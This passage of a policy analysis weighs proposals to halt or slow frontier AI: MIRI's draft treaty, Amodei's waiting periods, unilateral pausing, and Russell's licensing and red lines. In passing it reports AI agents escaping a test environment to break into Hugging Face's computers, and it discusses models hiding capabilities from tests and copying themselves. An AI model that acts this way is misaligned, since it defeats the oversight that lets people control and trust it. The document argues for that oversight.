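The most serious technical objection is that a fixed limit on training computation provides less safety every year. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a given ability takes less computation to produce. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computation required falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would need 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week.

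More recent estimates are worse for the treaty. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho says his best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A fall that fast would cut the four years to two. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

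A researcher on MIRI's own governance team had already reached a higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The researcher sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by ability and tracked the least training computation any model had used to reach each level. The median fall in that amount was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold, which led one commenter on the full version to call the method unreliable. The commenter still agreed that threefold was too low.

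These estimates probably exaggerate how quickly a limit would fail to prevent superintelligence. The MIRI figures measure how fast developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. That is easier than reaching it first, partly because developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs, and nobody has a superintelligence to copy. Ho also thinks some of the measured progress comes from a few methods that help mainly in very large training runs. If a treaty stopped those runs, that part of the progress should slow too.

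Epoch AI also reports that the cost of getting a given level of performance out of AI has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured this cost on five benchmarks. On a hard science exam, for example, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The figure covers the cost of using models, not of training them, so we can't use it to judge how fast a training limit erodes. For the treaty, the fall mainly means that each year's permitted chips could do more work with existing models.

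Scher and colleagues respond to the erosion problem by proposing to restrict research as well. Their draft covers work that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training across many scattered sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on forbidden topics, monitor where they work now, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this oversight seem feasible.

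They admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But a nuclear weapons programme needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a few people looking for a new kind of AI might need only ordinary computers. The authors acknowledge that such groups would be hard to detect, and some algorithmic progress would surely continue.

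The draft's view of existing models also looks out of date. It says that once AI systems could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025, existing models were, according to the draft, not obviously good enough for this to matter. The Anthropic figures in the Cambridge paper suggest that this changed within a year. A treaty written now would probably need to monitor everyday use of AI, which the draft says would be more invasive than controls on training.

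Delay also lets more models spread to private computers, from which inspectors could hardly recall them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier.

### Inspections and secrets

Governments would begin with the biggest clusters because they are the easiest to find. Under the timetable, clusters above 10,000 H100s would be monitored from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. One article gives countries 120 days to gather all clusters above the limit into declared facilities, but according to an appendix, the search for the smallest is expected to take two years. Smuggling makes the chips harder to count, and the authors think that between 100,000 and a million H100s had already entered China illegally.

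Inspectors at the declared sites would use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between chips. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would largely confine the chips to permitted uses. The technical body could order an owner to switch off any chips it couldn't verify.

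Scher and colleagues concede that foreign inspectors could learn commercial and military secrets. They would forbid inspectors to take data out of a training site, and would rely more on automated checks at sensitive facilities such as military data centres. However, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A French or Indian company might reasonably see that as a reason for its government to stay out of the agreement.

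The rules for surprise inspections have the opposite problem, because they protect the two great powers too much. The treaty's Executive Council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each surprise inspection unanimously. As drafted, either country could therefore block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own intelligence operation against the other and by offering whistleblowers asylum.

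### Force, and who controls it

If a government or group broke the rules, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include hacking an AI project, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could take these actions on its own, and the others promise not to retaliate. Members could also target countries that never signed. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked if it then pursued superintelligence.

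Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think open threats deter better than vague ones. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it is much harder to imagine the United States bombing a data centre in China, or China bombing one in the United States, without risking nuclear war.

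The treaty would also concentrate power. Governments would know where nearly every AI chip was and what the leading researchers were doing, and two of them would run the system. The authors accept that a government could abuse this power, but they argue that the present course is worse, since a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a fair comparison with an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that their treaty would be safer than a looser agreement with fewer powers to abuse.

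### How long it would last, and looser versions

The treaty has no expiry date. The authors suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Development would then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The Executive Council can change the treaty only unanimously, so either Washington or Beijing could prolong the halt after everyone else was satisfied.

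During a halt that long, people would keep today's AI and could still build specialised systems for tasks such as drug discovery, but they would lose whatever more capable general systems might have done for them. The authors list this loss among the drawbacks, along with damage to industry and financial markets and the end of America's lead in AI. They think a 10 percent risk of extinction outweighs all of these. Someone who puts the risk far lower, or who is dying of a disease that better AI might cure, could reasonably disagree.

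Other supporters of a ban would restrict less. Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also limit how fast a system may compute while running, and hold developers of dangerous systems legally liable. He mainly wants to prevent AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and would still allow powerful tools that lack one of the three.

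*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years, whereas MIRI's halt is open-ended. It also puts more weight than MIRI's plan on forbidding particular abilities, such as improving other AIs or breaking out of a closed environment, and on licensing the AI development that is still allowed. The idea of a treaty is older than all three plans. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a worldwide moratorium that borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

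If Ho's guess of tenfold a year is right, the thousandfold gap in computation between Aguirre's limit and MIRI's equals three years of progress in algorithms and data. A model trained at Aguirre's limit today would be about as capable as one trained at MIRI's limit three years from now, if research continued at its present pace. Colossus 2 could reach Aguirre's limit in about eight days. Aguirre's limit would therefore burden society much less than MIRI's, but it would permit AI considerably closer to whatever level turns out to be dangerous.

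## Who wants a pause or a slower pace, and how much time would it buy?

Scientists have suggested two ways to gain time that stop short of a treaty forbidding superintelligence. In a pause, developers stop making frontier models more capable, either for a set period or until they meet some condition. With pacing, they continue but more slowly. Supporters of the two argued fiercely from September to December 2026, mostly over a plan from Amodei that would require his own company to slow down.

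Many people want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to extinction. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) is an explainer for friends who worry more about things like lost jobs. It cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it too slow.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Amodei wrote that studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He finds today's models far more instructive. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two"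 to work on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

His September essay has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
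2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help with this, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Anthropic committed to working with the evaluators whatever its competitors did, and had begun by late November. Amodei considers them essential because otherwise outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also pointed out that Amodei's worries, though serious,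 had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei now calls for a federal law, which partly answers the point about penalties. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

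Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it in research to make later models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could presumably still test the model, sell it and use it for safety research in the meantime. Amodei wants to keep recursive self-improvement from going ahead without human involvement.

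Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. As an experiment, it will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

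Amodei's position on China is less clear. An agreement could range from a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House has taken steps to set up and which he applauds, to a worldwide freeze. In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. A week later, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would remove only the first of these reasons. Either that reason matters far more to him than the other two, or he has become more willing to stop than his essay suggests.

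### What his rivals agreed to

The first essay appeared on the morning of 12 September. Within nine hours, the leaders of the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) collects their posts. Musk, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

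These posts committed the companies to very little. Musk named no measures. In his reply, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered, which is a real concession but doesn't slow development. Hassabis pointed to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body. None of the three said how much slower development should be, for how long, or who should decide.

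*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from Trump as the obstacles to going further. The companies still kept asking for rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. Such limits would bind competitors too, so each company had a reason to ask for them.

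### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI will speed up AI research, and has used it to estimate what Amodei's measures would achieve. It tracks two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good at AI research as the best people and fully automates the work. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar jobs. Lifland gives these median delays:

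| Measure | What arrives later | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

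Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high and each figure for the longer wait is the middle of a wide range. He also describes some of the assumptions as generous. The 60 to 90 day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, while Amodei's version covers only "significantly greater" capabilities. A company might get round Amodei's version by improving its models in many small steps. The 14-day figures depend on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI doesn't, OpenAI may reach the milestones first.

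A waiting period can delay research by less than its full length because the company can keep using the older model. In a much simpler calculation than the project's, suppose a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, and the company has to wait *W* days before using it. During the wait, the old model does work that the new one would have done in *W*/*s* days, so the wait sets the company back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back 7 days. The setback is 12.6 days if the new model makes research ten times as fast, and a little over one day if it makes research only 10 percent faster.

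In a rough estimate, Häggström assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of its model Claude before it could no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that progress would stop during each wait. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days. If the old model kept working during the waits and each new one doubled the speed, they would add only 42 days. Häggström says six generations may be a gross overestimate, so he would hardly be surprised by a lower figure.

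The calculation also depends on how much automation speeds up research, which people dispute. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much faster AI will advance as a result. If the effect is small, *s* is close to 1 and a waiting period gains little time, though it also places little burden on companies. It would have its greatest effect in the runaway case that Amodei fears, which is a point in favour of his design.

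The six-week pretraining delay has little effect in the project's model because Anthropic's other research continues, so the training run can use six more weeks of improved methods when it starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, since six weeks may matter a lot to a company's market position but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also put off the run to work on security and alignment, and a forecast of capabilities doesn't measure the value of that work.

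Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but in this model his 60 to 90 day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by only three and a half to five months, about 1.7 times the length of the wait. If the same ratio held for longer waits, which it may not, a one-year delay would require a wait of about seven months and a two-year delay about fourteen. The agency he proposes could order waits that long, but by then companies would be doing their research with models more than a year old, and they would surely fight it.

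### Pause first, then negotiate

Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. He believes people won't soon learn, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI helps with the safety research, and that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably can't get enough time without an international agreement.

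The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause before it negotiates an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the Americans are serious. Lifland cites the plan in *AI 2040* and MIRI's draft treaty as examples of a suitable deal. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down.

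So Lifland would stop before a deal, while Amodei would stop only as part of one. The obvious objection to pausing first is that negotiations could take longer than the six months or so in which MIRI expects the nearest Chinese company to catch up. America would then have used up its lead before it knew whether China would agree. Supporters can reply that China has little reason to believe in American restraint while American companies are racing, but nobody knows whether Chinese leaders would see a pause as a sign of sincerity or just as an opportunity.

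In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but the project's *How to pace the US frontier* allows that it may be good to start with domestic rules.

For pacing at home, Lifland favours a cap on research compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments, training runs and, increasingly, AI systems that do researchers' work. The cap would not restrict the computing power used to serve customers. Because automated researchers need chips to run on, it would limit how many could work at once. It would also cover older models, which could keep doing research under a waiting period. MIRI's main limit, by contrast, applies to each training run separately.

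Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Somebody would have to judge whether the safety measures are good enough, and Lifland expects those judgements to be contested because the science of risk assessment is still so weak. He still supports giving the government this power because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work, but he thinks a cap would control the pace better.

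A compute cap is simpler to define but may still be hard to enforce. The same chips can serve customers and do the company's internal work, and a model writing software for a customer looks much like one writing software for the company that made it. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap, as they would MIRI's limit, so the government would probably have to keep lowering the cap.

### Is slower any safer?

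Häggström's main objection would also apply to a much longer waiting period. He had used the image of a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon who brakes from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he decided that this had been too generous to Amodei and that 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

Slowing AI development would make disaster less likely only if clear warnings came before the point of no return and companies acted on them. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from today's models and would understand the danger much better with more time. Häggström thinks developers have no idea how close they are to the point of no return. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Anthropic would be making that decision with a great deal of money at stake.

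Slowing down could still help even if nobody ever sees clearly where the danger begins. Researchers might improve their alignment methods by trial and error, or governments might use the extra months to agree on a halt. The fog comparison leaves out both possibilities, because the canyon stays the same however long the driver takes to reach it.

Hinton has supported both kinds of measure, so neither Amodei nor Häggström can quite claim him as an ally against the other. In October 2025 he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and in September 2026 he co-wrote the Cambridge paper, which suggests a speed limit. These positions are compatible, since someone can want developers to stay well short of superintelligence and also to approach it more slowly.

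### Should one company stop alone?

Everyone in this dispute could accept some agreement under which all the companies slow down or stop. They disagree most sharply about what a company should do before such an agreement exists. Häggström holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. He supports a policy that both sides call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, opposed it in a November 2026 post, "Against SURA". Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in its defence. Irving takes a middle position and favours a conditional pause.

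Amodei's company has said that if one laboratory paused, it "would change who the front-runner is" and not much else. A simple game shows when that argument works. Companies A and B each choose to race or to stop. Suppose a company earns 10 points from the market if it races alone, 5 if both race, and 4 if both stop and go on selling the models they have. A company that stops while its rival races earns nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both race, 15 percent if one does, and zero if neither does. A's payoff is its market gain minus the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the points it would lose in one. If both race and A would lose 60 points in a catastrophe, its payoff is 5 − 0.2 × 60 = −7.

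| What the companies do | A's payoff if catastrophe costs 20 | If it costs 60 | If it costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A stops, B races | −3 | −9 | −30 |
| A races, B stops | 7 | 1 | −20 |
| Both race | 1 | −7 | −35 |

If a catastrophe would mean losing 20 points, company A does better by racing whatever company B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each instead of the 4 they would each get if both stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop won't hold unless somebody enforces it. If the loss is 60, A does best by stopping if B will stop and racing if B will race, so the companies mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. If the loss is 200, A does better by stopping whatever B does.

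The July employee letter described something like the first two cases when it said that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei would reportedly support a pause if China joined and could prove it, which fits the middle column. Häggström rejects this sort of bargaining on moral grounds, but his advice matches that in the last column.

Even 200 is low for a catastrophe that might kill everyone, since it makes extinction only 20 times as bad as winning the market is good. But a higher number favors stopping alone only if stopping lowers the risk. A gains by stopping alone only if the reduction in risk, multiplied by the harm of a catastrophe, exceeds the 5 points of market gain it gives up. If stopping lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15, as assumed here, the harm has to be above 100. If Anthropic is right that another company would take the lead, there may be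 no reduction, and then A should keep racing however terrible the catastrophe would be. If the company that takes over is more reckless, stopping could even raise the risk.

The "raise awareness" half of SURA matters because a leading AI company that shut down its research and told the world why might frighten governments into acting. If that brought the risk down to 10 percent, stopping alone would be the better choice whenever the harm from a catastrophe exceeded 50. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how politicians, the public and rival companies would react. There is no direct evidence on this empirical question, because no leading company has tried SURA.

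Amodei has another reason for staying in front, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that his method works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) uses that admission against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less need to push the frontier forward. This is a good argument for Anthropic to slow down somewhat, but a weaker one for stopping completely, since a company that no longer builds frontier models would have trouble recruiting the people who want to build them safely.

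A conditional pause avoids some of the difficulty of stopping alone. A company might promise to stop if its rivals do (the sensible strategy in the middle column) or if its own tests reveal a dangerous ability. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* sets out an early scheme that combines both conditions. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails pauses the relevant work. The others hear about it and pause similar work, and they all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The tests are the weak point, because a model that recognises a test might hide what it can do.

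In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination should be so hard. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that competition forces them to race, but they could talk to one another. Five months later they all publicly agreed that AI should slow down, which makes her question harder to dismiss. If they mean what they say about the danger, they are not in the first column, and they lack a way to check on each other, which embedded evaluators could partly provide. But the four men don't control the Chinese companies, and each of them answers to investors who may rate the danger much lower than he does.

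The game is less symmetrical between countries. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In the table, a joint halt might then be worth 4 points to the United States but 0 to China. If a catastrophe subtracts 60 points, China would get 1 point by racing while the United States stopped and 0 by stopping too, so it would race. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A penalty of 2 points would be enough here, because racing would then bring China −1. Real governments can't know their payoffs this precisely, and China could respond with a threat of its own.

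## Who wants safety proved before release, and who wants developers to pay for harm?

Amodei compares pacing the frontier to the safety car in Formula 1, which comes out when the track is dangerous and makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. Russell thinks the comparison is wrong, because safety requirements shouldn't depend on how much time a slowdown gives developers. He would hold AI to the same rule as a new airliner, which has to wait for its government certificate even if the tests take more than a year. According to InternetUA's report on his September 2026 article in the *Guardian*, he compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new plane every year and hoping to finish the tests in time.

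A rule like Russell's applies before anyone is hurt. Bengio and Aguirre both want to strengthen liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. A regulator approving a model has to judge a danger that has not yet appeared, whereas a court can judge what happened. But liability is useful only if someone survives to sue and the defendant can pay.

### Licences and the burden of proof

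Russell asked for much the same thing in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He wanted the government to license AI providers and to register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. A new federal agency would write the detailed rules, because the technology changes too fast for Congress. He didn't think licensing had to be onerous. He pointed out that American restaurants need about ten kinds of permit, and some 50,000 new ones still open every year.

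Russell also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers. Companies that make medicines, aircraft, nuclear plants or even sandwiches must show that their products meet stated safety criteria before selling them. If AI developers could not do the same, he wrote, "so be it."

Suppose half the experts who examine a new model think it might escape its operators' control, and the other half doubt it. The developer could release the model if the regulator had to prove it dangerous, but not if the developer had to prove it safe. Evidence about advanced AI will probably remain inconclusive for years, so the outcome of most cases could depend on who bears the burden of proof.

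No company is likely to accept that burden alone. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell says that if a chief executive refused to release another system until someone solved the control problem, the investors would fire him and the company would go out of business. Amodei and Hassabis have said they would stop if everyone did, which Russell takes as a signal that governments need to step in. One chief executive told him that governments probably won't act until there is a Chernobyl-scale disaster, and that this is the best case.

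Licensing also has to deal with people who would never apply for a licence. Russell concedes that policing the spread of software is essentially impossible, but only a few manufacturers can make advanced chips, so he suggested requiring computers to check each program before running it. At first, they could check for a cryptographic signature from an authorised software producer. Later, each program could carry a mathematical proof of its safety for the hardware to verify. Russell says the switch would take a huge effort from governments, industry and users. Until the proofs arrived, whoever authorised the producers would also have great power over what people could run on their own computers.

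### What makes a red line enforceable

Russell told the senators that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. It is fairly easy to say what a safe aircraft does, but a general-purpose AI can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposed starting with plainly unacceptable behaviour, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. A provider whose system did either would have to withdraw it from the market immediately, and might also pay a fine. Providers would also need a reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies. "It puts the existential risk on the company," he said of such rules (Fortune, 2023).

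The Global Call for AI Red Lines left governments to choose the lines, so somebody still has to draft them. A good draft lets an inspector establish a breach from records, without working out what the system was trying to do. Under a rule such as "no AI system may copy its weights to a computer that its operator has not authorised", the operator would keep a list of authorised machines and the inspector would compare it with the network logs. Lawyers would have to settle some details, such as whether a system that trains a smaller model on its own outputs is copying itself, but most cases would be clear.

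By contrast, a rule that "no AI system may manipulate people" would be very hard to enforce. Russell takes manipulation seriously and thinks social media algorithms already do it. But advertisers, teachers and friends all try to change people's minds, and two honest inspectors could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the AI had manipulated the user. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made in July 2023 were weak for a different reason, because, as Russell complained, the companies promised only to "give significant attention" to the several kinds of unacceptable behaviour they listed.

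Even a clear line can miss the danger, because a system that has never copied itself may still do so once it is more capable. Russell describes his requirements as necessary but not sufficient for safety, but he also expects them to push companies to research how to make AI predictable and controllable. To be sure that a model will never copy itself, a developer has to understand it well enough to predict its behaviour.

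The 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the 2023 version. Breaking into another company's computers was on Russell's list of unacceptable behaviours, but OpenAI's agents did it after leaving a test environment. Taking a product off the market does nothing about a model that escapes before its developer sells it. Russell now puts more weight on proving safety beforehand. InternetUA reports that he describes red lines as requiring developers to prove a system safe before anyone uses it.

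### One in 100 million a year

Russell would limit the risk of losing control of AI to one in 100 million a year. By contrast, he says, some company leaders estimate the risk at one in ten or one in five. A one-in-ten risk, if spread over ten years, would be about 1.05 percent a year, roughly a million times his limit.

His figure is less extreme than it may sound. If loss of control killed all 8 billion people, a yearly risk of one in 100 million would mean an average of 80 deaths a year, roughly the scale of deaths from airline crashes. At 1.05 percent a year, the average would be 84 million, well above the 60 million or so people who now die each year from all causes.

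Somebody who counts lives this way might accept more risk in return for AI's benefits. If AI could prevent one in every hundred deaths, it would save 600,000 people a year. Counting only people alive today, that benefit would justify a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1 in 13,000. This is thousands of times higher than Russell's limit, but a risk of 1.05 percent a year would still exceed it by a factor of about 140. Counting future generations would lower the acceptable risk further.

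Showing that a system meets Russell's limit is much harder. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* years is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* reaches 3. A regulator would therefore need about 300 million years of operation without a failure to be 95 percent confident, from experience alone, that the risk is below one in 100 million. Even with a million copies running at once, this would take 300 years, and copies with the same weights might all fail together.

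Aviation regulators have a similar problem. They want catastrophic failures to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test a new aircraft for that long. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. If an aircraft has three hydraulic systems that fail independently, each about once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is about one in a billion.

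Russell recalled in his testimony that AI researchers used to build systems from components they understood, much as aeronautical engineers do, and could mostly predict how a system would behave. Then deep learning took over, and developers now train huge networks whose internal workings they can't explain. A government could copy aviation's rule that the maker must prove safety, but regulators can't yet apply aviation's method of proof to these networks. In the long term, Russell wants developers to build AI that people can prove safe.

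### Amodei's version of the aviation regulator

Amodei also uses the comparison with aircraft, but for a milder rule. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that governments regulate AI the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, looking for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

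Until then, Anthropic had mainly asked for transparency laws. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now considers the risks undeniable. His main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity. He accepts that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and that they might then need tougher rules, but he doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

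Amodei himself describes a weakness of this step-by-step approach. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He also worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. If governments wait until each new danger is well defined, they could easily fall behind again.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version of the proposal the same month. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training that uses even a tenth of that computing power, so it would forbid every new model large enough to fall under Anthropic's rules. A small company that used better algorithms to train a dangerous model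 with less computing power could escape Anthropic's rules. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says it may make sense to introduce a threshold based on capabilities.

Each covered company would publish a report on its risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then publish a review, and could say that the company had understated the danger. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and an unredacted copy of the report. Anthropic expects some companies to look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

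Anthropic offers several designs for the power to block models. In one, an agency could act only if the company failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk. Another design would require the agency to go to court before imposing anything.

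If a company did everything properly, and a qualified evaluator with plenty of time reported that nobody could tell whether its model was safe, none of those conditions would clearly apply, so the model could stay on the market under Anthropic's scheme. Russell's rule would have barred its release. Anthropic's framework also has the evaluator review a periodic report, but doesn't clearly require that review before each launch. The agency could therefore halt the use of a dangerous model, but it might not have inspected the model before people started using it.

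The gap has narrowed since June. Amodei wrote in September that models above a certain capability level should have certificates showing that they meet specified safety criteria, and Russell noted that this was close to his own position. In November Amodei proposed letting the government also block a model's training and its use inside the company.

### Can anyone judge a safety case?

A developer who must prove safety has to present a safety case, and the AI Futures Project doubts that this can work yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a scheme in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled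 judgements while under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects the companies to carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

People who favour different policies agree that the science needed to assess AI safety is missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a blueprint for federal rules because its most important requirements, including outside audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. *Flying blind into the AI age*, by Osborne and Barez at Oxford (2026), calls for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Anthropic admits that there is no mature system of independent evaluation, and proposes starting with the available evaluators and using public money to develop more.

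Russell's principle offers an answer to Westover. If a developer can't prove that its system is safe, the regulator should refuse approval. Not knowing whether a system is safe is then a reason to wait, and the lack of a good method is mostly the developer's problem. This reasoning is sound, but it works only if the regulator is willing to refuse every applicant, perhaps for many years.

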